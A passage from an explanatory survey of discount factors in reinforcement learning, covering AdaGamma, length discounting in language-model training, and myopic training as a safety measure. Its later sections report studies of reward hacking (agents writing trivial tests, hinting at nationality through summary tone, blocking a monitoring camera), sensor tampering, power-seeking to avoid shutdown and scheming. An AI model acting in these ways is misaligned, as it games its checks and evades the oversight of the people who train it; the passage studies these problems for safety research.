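Wang and colleagues compared the two training methods on a navigation task, using five random seeds and soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience. When the network minimised the ordinary prediction error, its discounts settled at about 0.911 in almost every state, with a standard deviation of 0.0014. With AdaGamma's separate target, they averaged 0.971, with a standard deviation of 0.022. Without the extra penalties that keep γ away from its limits, minimising the ordinary prediction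 error drove the discounts straight to the minimum of 0.9. The effect on behaviour was small, with the agent scoring 26.4 using the ordinary prediction error and 27.2 using the separate target.

They also trained SAC and PPO with a range of fixed discounts. The average rewards on two of the robot tasks were as follows.

| Training γ | SAC, Humanoid | PPO, Humanoid | SAC, Ant | PPO, Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
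| 0.9 | 724 | 305 | 1,223 | 750 |
| 0.95 | 3,280 | 349 | 3,237 | 823 |
| 0.97 | 6,185 | 315 | 3,602 | 893 |
| 0.98 | 6,346 | 356 | 3,761 | 995 |
| 0.99 | 5,371 | 412 | 3,101 | 990 |
| 0.999 | 5,576 | 448 | 918 | 1,034 |
| Learned by AdaGamma | 6,908 | 477 | 4,130 | 1,172 |

Among these fixed values, SAC did best at γ = 0.98 on both robots and PPO at γ = 0.999. The task and the score were the same for both algorithms, so the difference must come from how they learn. SAC's score on Ant fell by three-quarters between γ = 0.98 and γ = 0.999, although the higher value is closer to the undiscounted goal. The differences between PPO's scores are less certain because they are often no larger than the variation between seeds.

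AdaGamma had the highest average in every column. Its lead with SAC on Humanoid is far larger than the variation between seeds. On Ant, its lead of 369 is too small to establish with five seeds, because the standard deviation was 1,155 for AdaGamma and 1,693 for SAC at γ = 0.98. Wang and colleagues also fixed γ at the average value that AdaGamma had learned. With SAC on Humanoid, this gave 5,830 instead of 6,908, which they take as evidence that varying the discount between states helps. But AdaGamma's discounts also change during training, so comparing it with a single fixed value doesn't isolate the effect of varying them between states.

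The results on the navigation task are harder to explain by differences between states. In the main experiment, the reference discount slowly followed the average of the learned ones, a feature that Wang and colleagues had switched off when they compared the two training methods. With this feature on, SAC's learned discounts averaged 0.9989, just below the maximum of 0.999, so at most about 2% of states could have had a discount of 0.99 or less. The agent's average reward was still slightly higher than with a fixed γ of 0.9989 (28.3 against 27.1), but the difference was well within the variation between seeds.

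Wang and colleagues also tested AdaGamma outside simulation, in a system that recommends coupons to customers of JD Logistics, a Chinese delivery company. They randomly divided about a million users between SAC with AdaGamma and ordinary SAC for four weeks. Orders grew more in the AdaGamma group, although both groups received almost the same overall discount on their purchases. This test also kept the measure of success fixed. However, it compared AdaGamma with only one standard SAC system, so a better fixed γ might have produced some of the same gain.

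## Experiments on language models that decide when to stop

The simulated robots' episodes ended when the robots fell or ran out of time, but a language model that answers a question usually ends the episode itself. It writes one *token* (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time, and one of the tokens it can choose marks the end of the answer. Choosing this end token is an action like any other, so training can change when the model stops as well as what it writes.

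### An answer as an episode

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys how researchers apply reinforcement learning to language models. In the usual formulation, the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and each action adds one token. The next state is always the old text plus the new token, so the only randomness comes from sampling the tokens.

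The reward is typically zero until the response ends. In mathematics, for example, a program called a *verifier* then gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without discounting, the expected return is therefore the probability of answering correctly. Ayoub and colleagues add the usual absorbing state after the end token.

Training programs also set a maximum length for the model's output. Reaching it is a true ending if users of the finished model will face the same limit, and a truncation otherwise. In Ayoub and colleagues' formulation, the verifier judges whatever the model has written when it reaches the limit, which makes the limit part of the task.

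### What γ = 1 leaves undecided

Nearly all programs that train language models set the discount factor γ to 1, according to Yang and colleagues. The length limit already keeps the return finite, and discount factors common in robotics would nearly erase the reward. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for a correct answer would shrink to 0.007 if the answer took 500 tokens, and to about two billionths if it took 2,000.

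With γ = 1, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 whether it takes 50 tokens or 5,000. As with the undiscounted robot in Sutton and Barto's maze, finishing sooner does not by itself increase the return. Writing more increases the expected return only if the extra tokens make a correct answer more likely. When length doesn't affect accuracy, details of the training algorithm can determine how long the answers are.

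GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a widely used algorithm that needs no critic. For each question, the model writes a group of answers. The algorithm computes each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the tokens in an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

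The original version also averages over each answer's length, which divides the advantage among the answer's tokens. Suppose a right answer has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one has −1.

| Answer | Push on each token |
|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.01 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.01 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 |

Standard GRPO encourages right answers more strongly when they are short and discourages wrong answers less strongly when they are long. A model that often fails on hard questions can therefore drift towards long wrong answers, even though the reward ignores length. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of GRPO that avoids this bias by giving every token the answer's full advantage, as the basic policy gradient does. It credits an earlier paper with the same first author, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, with pointing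 out the bias.

### How much accuracy a discount trades for length

Ayoub and colleagues instead use γ to favour short answers. A correct answer of n tokens has a return of γ^(n−1), and a wrong answer has a return of 0. If the model answers correctly with probability p, its expected return is p times the average of γ^(n−1) over its correct answers.

When γ is very close to 1, γ^(n−1) is approximately 1 − (1−γ)(n−1). Averaging this over the correct answers gives

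return ≈ p × [1 − (1−γ)(L−1)],

where L is the average length of a correct answer. Each extra token in L costs about p(1−γ).

Suppose one policy answers correctly 80% of the time and takes 2,000 tokens to do so, while another is right 78% of the time and takes 500. The approximation makes their returns equal when

0.80 × [1 − 1,999(1−γ)] = 0.78 × [1 − 499(1−γ)],

which gives γ ≈ 0.999983. Below that value, the shorter and less accurate policy has the higher return. The effective horizon there is about 59,000 tokens, nearly 30 times the length of the longer answer, and yet the discount is already strong enough to cost two points of accuracy.

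Ayoub and colleagues prove that the approximation error is at most ½(H−1)(H−2)(1−γ)², where H is the length limit. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and γ = 0.999983, this bound is about 0.0006, small enough for the comparison to hold. At γ = 0.999 it is about 2, too large to be useful for a return that must lie between 0 and 1.

The threshold depends on how much the extra tokens help. If the additional 1,500 tokens raised the success rate from 40% to 80%, the longer answer would be better at any γ above about 0.99954. A single γ can therefore suit a question that needs long reasoning but slightly reduce accuracy on one where long reasoning helps only a little. To preserve accuracy on every question, γ must exceed the highest threshold for any of them.

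Ayoub and colleagues also prove that every Blackwell-optimal policy in this setting has the highest success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest correct answers on average. The theorem doesn't cover the length of wrong answers, because a wrong answer is worth zero at any length.

Discounting and a small penalty per token also differ on wrong answers, although Ayoub and colleagues describe the two as equivalent. Suppose the model is stuck, and another 1,000 tokens would give it a 1% chance of success. With discounting, continuing is worth slightly less than 0.01 and giving up is worth 0, so the model should continue. With a penalty of 0.00002 per token, continuing adds 0.02 in penalties for an expected gain of 0.01, so the model should submit a wrong answer at once. The step penalty gave the robot beside the pit the same reason to quit. A designer may want the model to quit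 on hopeless questions, but that is a different goal from maximising discounted reward.

### Shorter answers to mathematics questions

Ayoub and colleagues tested discounting by training four language models with GRPO, with and without a discount. They discounted only the reward for correctness and counted only the tokens spent on reasoning. If K is the number of reasoning tokens, the total reward is

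γ^K × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + a reward for correct formatting.

They did not discount the tokens of the final answer because discounting the whole response lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The model sometimes saved tokens by omitting tags that the verifier needed or dropping zeros from large numbers.

They also penalised the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself. They warn that without this penalty, a model that shortens its answers too quickly can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. Because shorter answers give the algorithm less text to learn from, they adjusted the number of answers per question where necessary, so that the discounted and undiscounted models trained on similar amounts of text.

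The researchers lowered γ as far below 1 as they could without reducing accuracy on the training questions. Among the discounts that met this condition, they reported the one that produced the shortest answers. The comparison therefore shows that a harmless discount exists for these models, but not that discounts are harmless in general. The article describes this search but doesn't list the selected values of γ.

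| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 217.6 | 170.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125.4 | 108.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, OlympiadBench | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

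The GSM8K and MATH results are the most reliable because each averages three training runs. Answers became 13% to 22% shorter, and accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points. Phi-4's larger accuracy changes are less certain. AIME 2025, a school competition, has only 30 questions, so the apparent gain amounts to fewer than two more correct answers per test.

Ayoub and colleagues then varied γ for a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, on GSM8K. Stronger discounts reliably shortened its answers but could reduce its accuracy, as the approximation predicts.

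### GRPO changes the strength of the discount

The threshold of 0.999983 assumes that training maximises the discounted return directly, but GRPO doesn't do this because it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a model answers a question correctly four times, using 100, 200, 300 and 400 reasoning tokens, and formats all four answers equally well. At γ = 0.9999, the answers earn 0.990, 0.980, 0.970 and 0.961. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3.

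At γ = 0.99999, the rewards are only about a tenth as far apart, but their standard deviation is also about a tenth as large, so the advantages are the same. At γ = 1, all four advantages are zero. On a question the model always answers correctly, even a very weak discount therefore pushes it towards short answers as much as a stronger one does.

The discount has much less effect when some of the answers are wrong. If two answers are wrong and the two right ones take 100 and 400 reasoning tokens, the right ones have advantages of 1.03 and 0.97 at γ = 0.9999, so the algorithm reinforces both almost equally.

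GRPO thus applies most of the pressure for brevity to questions the model already answers reliably, where shortening is least likely to do harm. This may help explain why Ayoub and colleagues could shorten answers without losing accuracy. It also means that a threshold calculated from the discounted return doesn't directly predict the γ at which a model trained with GRPO starts to lose accuracy.

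### Cutting the reasoning short

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, found what happens when the discount is too strong. Their method discounts hints given during the reasoning, instead of the final reward. The program cuts the reasoning into segments and, at each cut, makes the model answer several times with almost no further thought. The share of correct answers becomes the potential Φ of that point in the reasoning. A segment then earns a hint of

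γΦ(after) − Φ(before),

where γ falls from 1 towards a minimum of 0.9 as the segment gets longer.

For example, a long segment with γ = 0.9 that raises the chance of success from 0 to 0.3 receives a reward of 0.27, while one that produces the same gain from 0.6 to 0.9 receives only 0.21. The discount penalises long segments more when the model is already likely to be right.

These hints resemble the potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues, but they can change the optimal policy because their discount differs from the task's and varies with length. Ai and colleagues accept this because they want to add a preference for brevity. On five mathematics tests, the method raised the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from 52.1% with GRPO to 54.7%, and reduced its average answer length from 6,111 tokens to 4,165. The larger Qwen3-4B improved from 74.4% to 77.5% while using 23%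 fewer tokens.

Part of the improvement comes from the feedback the method provides during reasoning, not from the discount. A test of different minimum values isolates the discount's effect better. Lowering the minimum from 0.9 to 0.7 shortened the smaller model's answers on AIME 2024 from 6,164 tokens to 4,580, but Ai and colleagues report that performance collapsed because the model cut its reasoning short to avoid the length penalty.

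They had proved that every correct answer would score higher than every wrong one if the hints' weight was below 0.5. They used 0.3, and the proof doesn't depend on the minimum discount, so the guarantee should also have held when that discount was 0.7. It didn't prevent the collapse because it applies to finished answers, while the model has to decide how long to reason when its answer could still turn out right or wrong. Ayoub and colleagues' reward has the same guarantee, since a correct answer always earns something and a wrong one earns nothing for correctness. But a policy that is right 78% of the time can still score higher than one that is right 80% of the time.

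Ai and colleagues also describe how feedback during reasoning can encourage detours. An earlier method, MRT, gives each segment a bonus equal to the final result minus the chance of success at the start of the segment. If the answer is correct, a segment that starts with a 10% chance of success gets a bonus of 0.9, while one that starts at 80% gets 0.2. Training can therefore favour making the problem look harder and then recovering. In their experiment, the share of segments that reduced the chance of success rose sharply late in training with MRT, but declined steadily with their own method. This fits their explanation, but doesn't show that the model made detours to collect the bonus.

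### One discount per token or one per turn

A language model that uses tools works in turns. It writes a search query or a piece of code, receives the result and writes again. Liu and colleagues distinguish three ways to define an action in such a task:

- If each token is an action, an episode can last thousands of steps.
- If each response is an action, an episode has as many steps as turns.
- If the whole interaction is one action, the episode has a single step.

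Many projects use the last option because it lets them apply GRPO without changes. But a discount has no effect in a one-step episode, so this choice fixes γ at 1 and removes the incentive to finish in fewer turns. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier GRPO projects tried to make their agents efficient by adjusting the maximum number of turns instead.

Liu and colleagues tested a per-turn discount in a game where the model guesses a hidden number from 1 to 50 and is told after each guess whether the number is larger or smaller. Without a discount, a model that counts up from 1 earns as much as one that halves the range each time, provided it doesn't run out of turns. At γ = 0.9, a correct guess is worth 0.66 on the fifth turn and 0.08 on the twenty-fifth.

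They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on this game with a basic policy-gradient algorithm. With smaller values of γ, the model took fewer turns and approached what they give as the optimum, log₂(50) or about 5.6. That figure is slightly too high, because a lucky guess can end the game early, and a perfect binary search takes 4.86 guesses on average and at most 6. The trend still supports their conclusion that discounting moved the model towards binary search. This game is an unusually clear case because the quickest strategy doesn't sacrifice any accuracy.

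In *IterResearch*, Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2025) applied a per-round discount to a harder task, searching the web to answer research questions. Their agent earns 1 for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise. At γ = 0.995, the third round of a successful search has a reward of 0.99 if the search takes five rounds and 0.918 if it takes 20.

They compared this agent with one trained by the same algorithm without the discount. The discounted agent took an average of 18.04 rounds instead of 19.13, a reduction of 5.7%. Its average accuracy on six tests was 49.1%, against 48.3% without discounting. It did better on three tests, worse on two and equally well on one, so the results are better evidence that discounting slightly reduces the number of rounds than that it improves accuracy. Before reinforcement learning, the agent took an average of 16.45 rounds and answered 45.5% of questions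 correctly. Training therefore made searches longer with or without the discount, but the discount limited the increase.

The values of γ in these experiments can be compared only if the steps are comparable. If a round contains 500 tokens, a γ of 0.995 per round is equivalent to about 0.99999 per token. The choice of step also affects what the model learns to avoid.

| Agent | Turns | Total tokens | Value at γ = 0.995 per turn | Value at γ = 0.99999 per token |
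|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few long turns | 5 | 10,000 | 0.980 | 0.905 |
| Many short turns | 20 | 4,000 | 0.909 | 0.961 |

A discount per turn favours the first agent, and a discount per token favours the second. With a discount per turn, thinking longer within a turn does not shrink the discounted reward, and may increase it if it saves a search. With a discount per token, a search that takes only a few words to request shrinks the discounted reward by almost nothing, even if the search is slow or expensive. The designer should therefore choose the step according to which resource is scarce.

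The experiments also differ in how they apply the discount. Ayoub and colleagues give every token in an answer the same discounted reward, as the full policy-gradient formula requires. The other two projects start the discount afresh at each turn, so they leave out the factor γᵗ that Nota and Thomas examined. Over 18 rounds at γ = 0.995, this factor stays above 0.91, so leaving it out probably matters little for a typical search.

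### Answers that reach the length limit

If a length limit applies only during training, Pardo and colleagues' method would bootstrap from the unfinished answer, using an estimate of how likely the model was to succeed. But GRPO has no critic to provide this estimate. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all methods for language models use complete returns rather than bootstrapping. A program without a critic can score an overlong answer as a failure or *mask* it, leaving it out of the update.

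The two treatments can favour different policies. Suppose a careful policy finishes within the limit half the time and gets 80% of those answers right. With no limit, it would also get 80% right. A quick policy always finishes and gets 50% right. A third policy finishes only the 10% of questions it finds easy, gets 95% of those right, and repeats itself until the limit on the rest.

| Policy | Score if overlong answers fail | Score if they are masked | Accuracy with no limit |
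|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Quick | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Answers only easy questions | 9.5% | 95% | 9.5% |

If users will face the same limit, the quick policy is the best of the three, and scoring overlong answers as failures correctly favours it. If the limit exists only to save computing time, the careful policy is best, and scoring its unfinished answers as failures penalises sound reasoning for being long. Masking unfinished answers removes that penalty, but it also removes the incentive to finish. Because wrong answers are still penalised, a model does better by running past the limit when its answer would probably be wrong.

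How to treat overlong answers therefore also depends on what they contain. On hard questions, Ai and colleagues found that many answers from their GRPO-trained model ended close to the limit of 32,768 tokens. They interpret these as failed attempts in which the model repeated itself or became incoherent, not as sound reasoning that needed more room. This cluster largely disappeared with their own method. If they are right, masking such answers during training would keep repetition and incoherence from being penalised. The length limit may not be the cause, however, because the original GRPO only weakly discourages long wrong answers, which could produce a similar cluster.

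Yang and colleagues describe several methods that put pressure on length without relying on a single fixed cut-off:

- ThinkPrune gives zero reward to any answer above a limit and tightens the limit in stages, so the model can learn to compress its reasoning gradually.
- DAPO subtracts a penalty that starts at a set length and grows with the overrun, so an answer that is slightly too long loses less than one that is far too long.
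- LEASH adjusts its penalty during training, making it stronger when answers exceed a target length and weaker when they are shorter.

All three change the reward and leave γ at 1. Yang and colleagues note that researchers have not yet systematically studied how such penalties interact with a discount. Training with both could easily penalise a model twice for the same tokens, and a γ that was harmless on its own might then reduce accuracy.

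### Telling the model its budget

Unlike Pardo and colleagues' robots, a language model can in principle work out how many tokens it has used, because its state includes everything it has written. However, it may have no information about the token limit.

A model trained with one fixed limit can learn that limit from experience, but what it learned will be wrong if the limit later changes. LCPO, another method in Yang and colleagues' survey, puts a target length in the question and combines the reward for a correct answer with a penalty based on length. Because the target is part of the state, the model can learn to reason briefly for one user and at length for another. A discount doesn't let users control length this way after training, because γ affects only how the model learns.

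An agent that works for a long time may lose track of how much time has passed. At each round, the web-search agent built by Chen and colleagues receives only the question, a report it has written for itself, and its latest action with the result, because its full history would soon fill its memory. This state includes no count of rounds unless the agent records one in its report.

They trained the agent with a limit of 32 rounds and then allowed it up to 2,048. On 200 questions from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, accuracy rose as they raised the limit from 2 rounds to 2,048. Their main analysis gives an increase from 5.5% to 50.1%, while their abstract gives 3.5% to 42.5%. In an appendix, which also uses the 42.5% figure, they report 15.2% accuracy at the training limit of 32 rounds.

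With the highest limit, the agent used an average of 80.1 rounds, so it had not learned to stop by round 32. The Hopper agent also kept going far beyond its training limit, but its algorithm bootstrapped at that limit, while the search agent earned nothing unless it gave a correct answer. The search agent's lack of a clock may have helped, since it couldn't learn to behave differently near round 32.

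When the limit is real, an agent that can't see how many rounds are left is at a disadvantage, as it was in the Last Moment problem. If it could see this number, it could give its best guess just before time ran out and still use the extra rounds when the limit was longer.

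## Theory and experiments on short-sighted training as a safety measure

In the experiments so far, designers shortened an agent's horizon to help it learn or to make it finish sooner. Some AI safety researchers have a safety reason for shortening it, which is that an agent that gains nothing from later rewards has less incentive to carry out long plans its designers didn't want, such as tampering with the sensor that measures its reward.

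Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step for honest work. It can give up one step's reward to tamper with the sensor, and then collect 2 points on every later step. Tampering loses 1 point now and adds γ/(1−γ) points later, after discounting, so it gives a higher total discounted reward at any discount factor γ above 0.5. The later gain is 99 points at γ = 0.99 and zero at γ = 0, so the myopic agent, which has γ = 0, keeps working honestly.

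Now suppose the agent can spend that step sharpening a tool, which doubles its honest output from then on. The numbers are the same as before, so the myopic agent doesn't sharpen it. The drawback of the proposal is that a low γ discourages useful investments as much as harmful ones. It also doesn't prevent tampering that increases reward immediately.

### Shutdown and keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) gives a theoretical argument for worrying about long horizons. It studies which actions are optimal for most reward functions, rather than for a single one. A state's *power* is, roughly, the best return an agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. States that keep more options open tend to have more power. When γ is close to 1, where the agent can end up in the long run matters most, and after shutdown it can only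 stay in one state.

For example, suppose an agent can shut down now or walk through d corridor states and then settle in the best of nine rooms. Each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, which the agent receives on every step it spends there. The shutdown state has a random reward too, unlike death in the theorems of Martin and colleagues, which is worth zero. The best of nine random rewards averages 0.9, while a single one averages 0.5. The probability that shutting down is optimal works out as

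0.5 − 0.4γ^d.

| Discount factor | Rooms 1 step away | Rooms 10 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 14% |
| Approaching 1 | 10% | 10% |

A short horizon removes the advantage of having nine rooms to choose from, but it doesn't make the agent favour shutdown. If work gave a reward on the next step and shutdown gave none, even an agent with γ = 0 would avoid shutdown on that step.

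An action that leads to more options is not always more likely to be optimal. In a small example by Turner and colleagues, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3, but going north is less likely to be optimal.

A more basic objection is that these theorems describe optimal policies. A trained policy need not be optimal, and designers don't pick reward functions at random. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) tries to extend the argument to agents that have learned some goal consistent with their training. Many goals fit the same training rewards, because those rewards do little to constrain the goal in states the agent never visited.

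The proof works by swapping rewards. If shutdown is optimal in a new situation under one possible goal, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than any state the agent could reach soon enough that discounting has little effect, and then keep revisiting. Swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of one of these states gives a goal under which shutdown is not optimal. With nine such states, every goal that favours shutdown has nine counterparts that don't, so at most one goal in ten favours it.

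The weaker assumption no longer requires the agent to maximise the reward it was trained on. It still requires the agent to act optimally for some reward function, and it requires all the goals that fit the agent's training to be equally likely. Someone who doubts that trained agents maximise anything so consistently can reject this assumption as well as the original.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

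Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the safety benefit of a short horizon without losing all foresight. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent learns to maximise

immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. No reward from a later step affects how training judges an earlier one. In practice, the program cuts each run into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each reward and then trains as usual.

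In the earlier example, an overseer who understands tools would approve of sharpening one but not of touching the sensor. The overseer's approval can therefore distinguish between two investments that γ discounts in the same way. Knox and Stone's myopic robots learned similarly, from trainers who judged each move.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the expected later return under an optimal policy, because the approval then supplies the part of the Bellman equation that myopia leaves out. If the approval equals the later return under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But when the reward function is faulty, the policy that maximises it may be what the designer wants to avoid. Approval that matched that policy's later return would bring the unwanted behaviour back, so MONA's safety depends on the overseer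 not valuing plans that lead to it.

The method targets multi-step *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high return through an unwanted strategy that takes at least two steps. It can't prevent a single action that earns a high reward for the wrong reason.

### Tests that are too easy to fail

In the main experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The code's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The test score counted a tenth as much as the code score.

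This gave the agent a reason to write easy tests. Suppose careful tests and trivial ones both score 1 for correctness, and the agent's code passes 60% of the careful tests but all the trivial ones. Ignoring the length penalty, the total reward is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 with careful tests and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 with trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the whole difference to the choice of trivial tests. With MONA, the reward for writing the tests is 0.1 either way, so the agent has no incentive to choose trivial ones.

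The researchers trained ten agents with each method, using 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the code's score could influence how the agent wrote tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents were clearly exploiting the tests. On a problem that asked for a sorted list, one ordinary agent repeated the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Leaving out that call made the ordinary agent's function eight characters shorter, which was worth 0.016 points. Later in training, the ordinary agents switched to returning a constant.

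The ordinary agents scored higher on their own tests, but the MONA agents did better on high-quality tests that neither had seen. Farquhar and colleagues show the scores only as curves, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. This limits how far the result generalises, since they believe the instruction affected exploration and learning in subtle ways.

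### Hidden messages and a blocked camera

They found the same pattern in two other tasks. In one, a language model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers had set up the task so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. Ordinary agents learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, while MONA agents scored about as well as they could without knowing the applicant's nationality.

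In the other task, an agent in a grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in a second box for another point. Agents with longer horizons were more likely to learn this trick. MONA also corrected an agent that already blocked the camera at the start of training, which is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards and doesn't just stop the agent from discovering the trick.

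A longer horizon doesn't always produce a higher return. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead takes the best path and scores 91, while one that looks two steps ahead scores −91. Similarly, myopia can't rule out every multi-step reward hack. If the first step of a hack earns a high reward by itself, a myopic agent may take it, and then take the next step for the same reason.

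### The overseer's forecast has to remain a forecast

MONA stops working if the approval depends on the actual outcome of the agent's action, because the approval then includes the later reward that the short horizon was meant to exclude. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing the approval on the decision that a frozen language model made after reading the summary. The agent learned to influence this model through the summary's tone, and nationality again affected the decisions.

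*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) follows up on this problem in the camera task. The following rates come from the original experiment's stored results.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |

These figures confirm the published contrast, but they come from the original runs, not an independent replication. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with simple models that learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best reported agent never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

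That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of the new tests used a single random seed. An agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat at it, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence about learned approval. Longer training could improve the agent or bring the cheating back.

Even with good approval, MONA gives up strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of "Move 37", a winning move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first thought was a blunder. A human overseer would probably not have approved it. In 2025 they advised against using MONA to train the systems of the time, because developers could usually detect reward hacking and correct the reward. They see the method as preparation for systems whose plans people can't evaluate. The case for giving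 up effective strategies therefore depends on how much long-term reward hacking goes undetected.

### How selection restores a longer horizon

Setting γ to 0 removes later rewards from the learning rule, but other parts of the training process may still respond to them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that change the situations they will face later, and tests whether a learner meant to ignore such effects does so.

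The test resembles a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its later self. On each step the agent can cooperate or defect, and defecting raises the current reward but lowers the next one. Suppose defecting gains 1 point now and loses 3 points on the next step, while cooperating changes nothing. An agent with discount factor γ should then defect if 1 > 3γ, which means γ is below 1/3.

Krueger and colleagues then add population-based training, an *outer loop* around the ordinary learning algorithm. Several learners train in parallel. After a fixed number of steps, the program ranks them by performance and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including everything the better learners have learned. It also makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate.

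In the example, an agent that defects throughout a ten-step interval gains 10 points and loses 27, for a total of −17. One that always cooperates scores 0. Each learner's own updates still favour defecting, but the selection horizon is the length of the interval, whatever γ is, so the program keeps the learners that have happened to cooperate more. If it ranked them after a single step from a fresh start, the defector would win 1 to 0.

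With this outer loop, learners with γ = 0 sometimes cooperated as if they valued the next reward. Q-learning sometimes failed the test even without selection among learners. This can happen when an agent can't see its previous action but usually repeats it, so that defecting tends to follow defecting. The agent then receives an average reward of 1 − 3 = −2 when it defects and about 0 when it cooperates, so it learns to cooperate.

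Krueger and colleagues found that learners passed the test when the program kept moving them between copies of the environment. A learner that defects then lowers the score of whichever learner enters that copy next, instead of its own.

Cooperation is harmless in this game, but the same process could favour any behaviour that brings more reward later. If a company trained several recommendation systems on immediate clicks and kept the one whose users were still active a month later, it would be selecting for effects over a month, including any changes the system had made to users' habits. Likewise, a developer who trained many MONA agents and kept the one with the highest total reward would favour any agent that had happened to find a reward hack.

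### Which period training rewards

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes the *intuitive episode* from the *incentivised episode*. The intuitive episode is the unit that designers have in mind, such as one game or one conversation. The incentivised episode is the period over which training pressures a model to produce good results. In the game above, the intuitive episode may be a single step, but selection after ten steps makes the incentivised episode ten steps long. Designers therefore have to examine the whole training process to find out how long the incentivised episode is.

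Even if they measure this period correctly, the model may care about what happens after it. Carlsmith examines this possibility because he worries about what he calls *scheming*, in which a model performs well in training to gain power later. Such a model needs a goal that extends beyond the episode.

One argument for expecting short-sighted training to produce long-term goals is that goals don't naturally come with time limits. A model trained to increase a shop's sales today might come to value sales in general. If it does as well today as a model that values only today's sales, training does not directly favour the narrower goal.

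A model that cares about tomorrow will sometimes give up reward today, and training will then work against that goal. Suppose a model is rewarded for each day's sales and can give up 1 sale today to gain 10 tomorrow. A model that also cares about tomorrow will accept, and get a lower training reward than one that cares only about today and refuses. Designers can look for this difference by creating many such choices, but the test only works if the model reveals its preference. A model that understood the test might refuse the trade so that training left its goal unchanged.

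Carlsmith also considers whether training could create long-term goals because they lead to good performance. If doing well in training is a good way to gain power, many long-term goals would give a model a reason to do well. But the model would have to understand its situation and work out this strategy, whereas a model whose goal is reward within the episode has a more direct reason to perform well.

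These arguments show a gap in the case for myopia, though they don't establish what a given training process will produce. A short training horizon removes one source of pressure towards long plans, but it doesn't guarantee a model with short-term goals. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit for MONA, which removes reinforcement learning's incentive for multi-step hacks but can't guarantee that the agent never carries one out.

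### Rewarding an agent for varying its run length

Another approach lets the agent plan ahead but tries to keep it from having preferences about how long it runs. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers a good ten-step run to a bad one, but has no preference between a ten-step run and a hundred-step run. The paper proves that, under some further conditions, the agent will ignore the probabilities of different run lengths when making decisions.

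For example, suppose an agent has a 90% chance of being shut down early. It earns 3 points in a short run and 30 in a long one, an average of 5.7. By giving up 1 point, it can reduce the chance of an early shutdown to 10%, which raises the average to 26.3, so an ordinary agent makes this trade. An agent of Thornley's kind compares short runs only with short runs and long runs only with long runs. The trade would lower its reward from 3 to 2 in a short run and from 30 to 29 in a long one, so it refuses.

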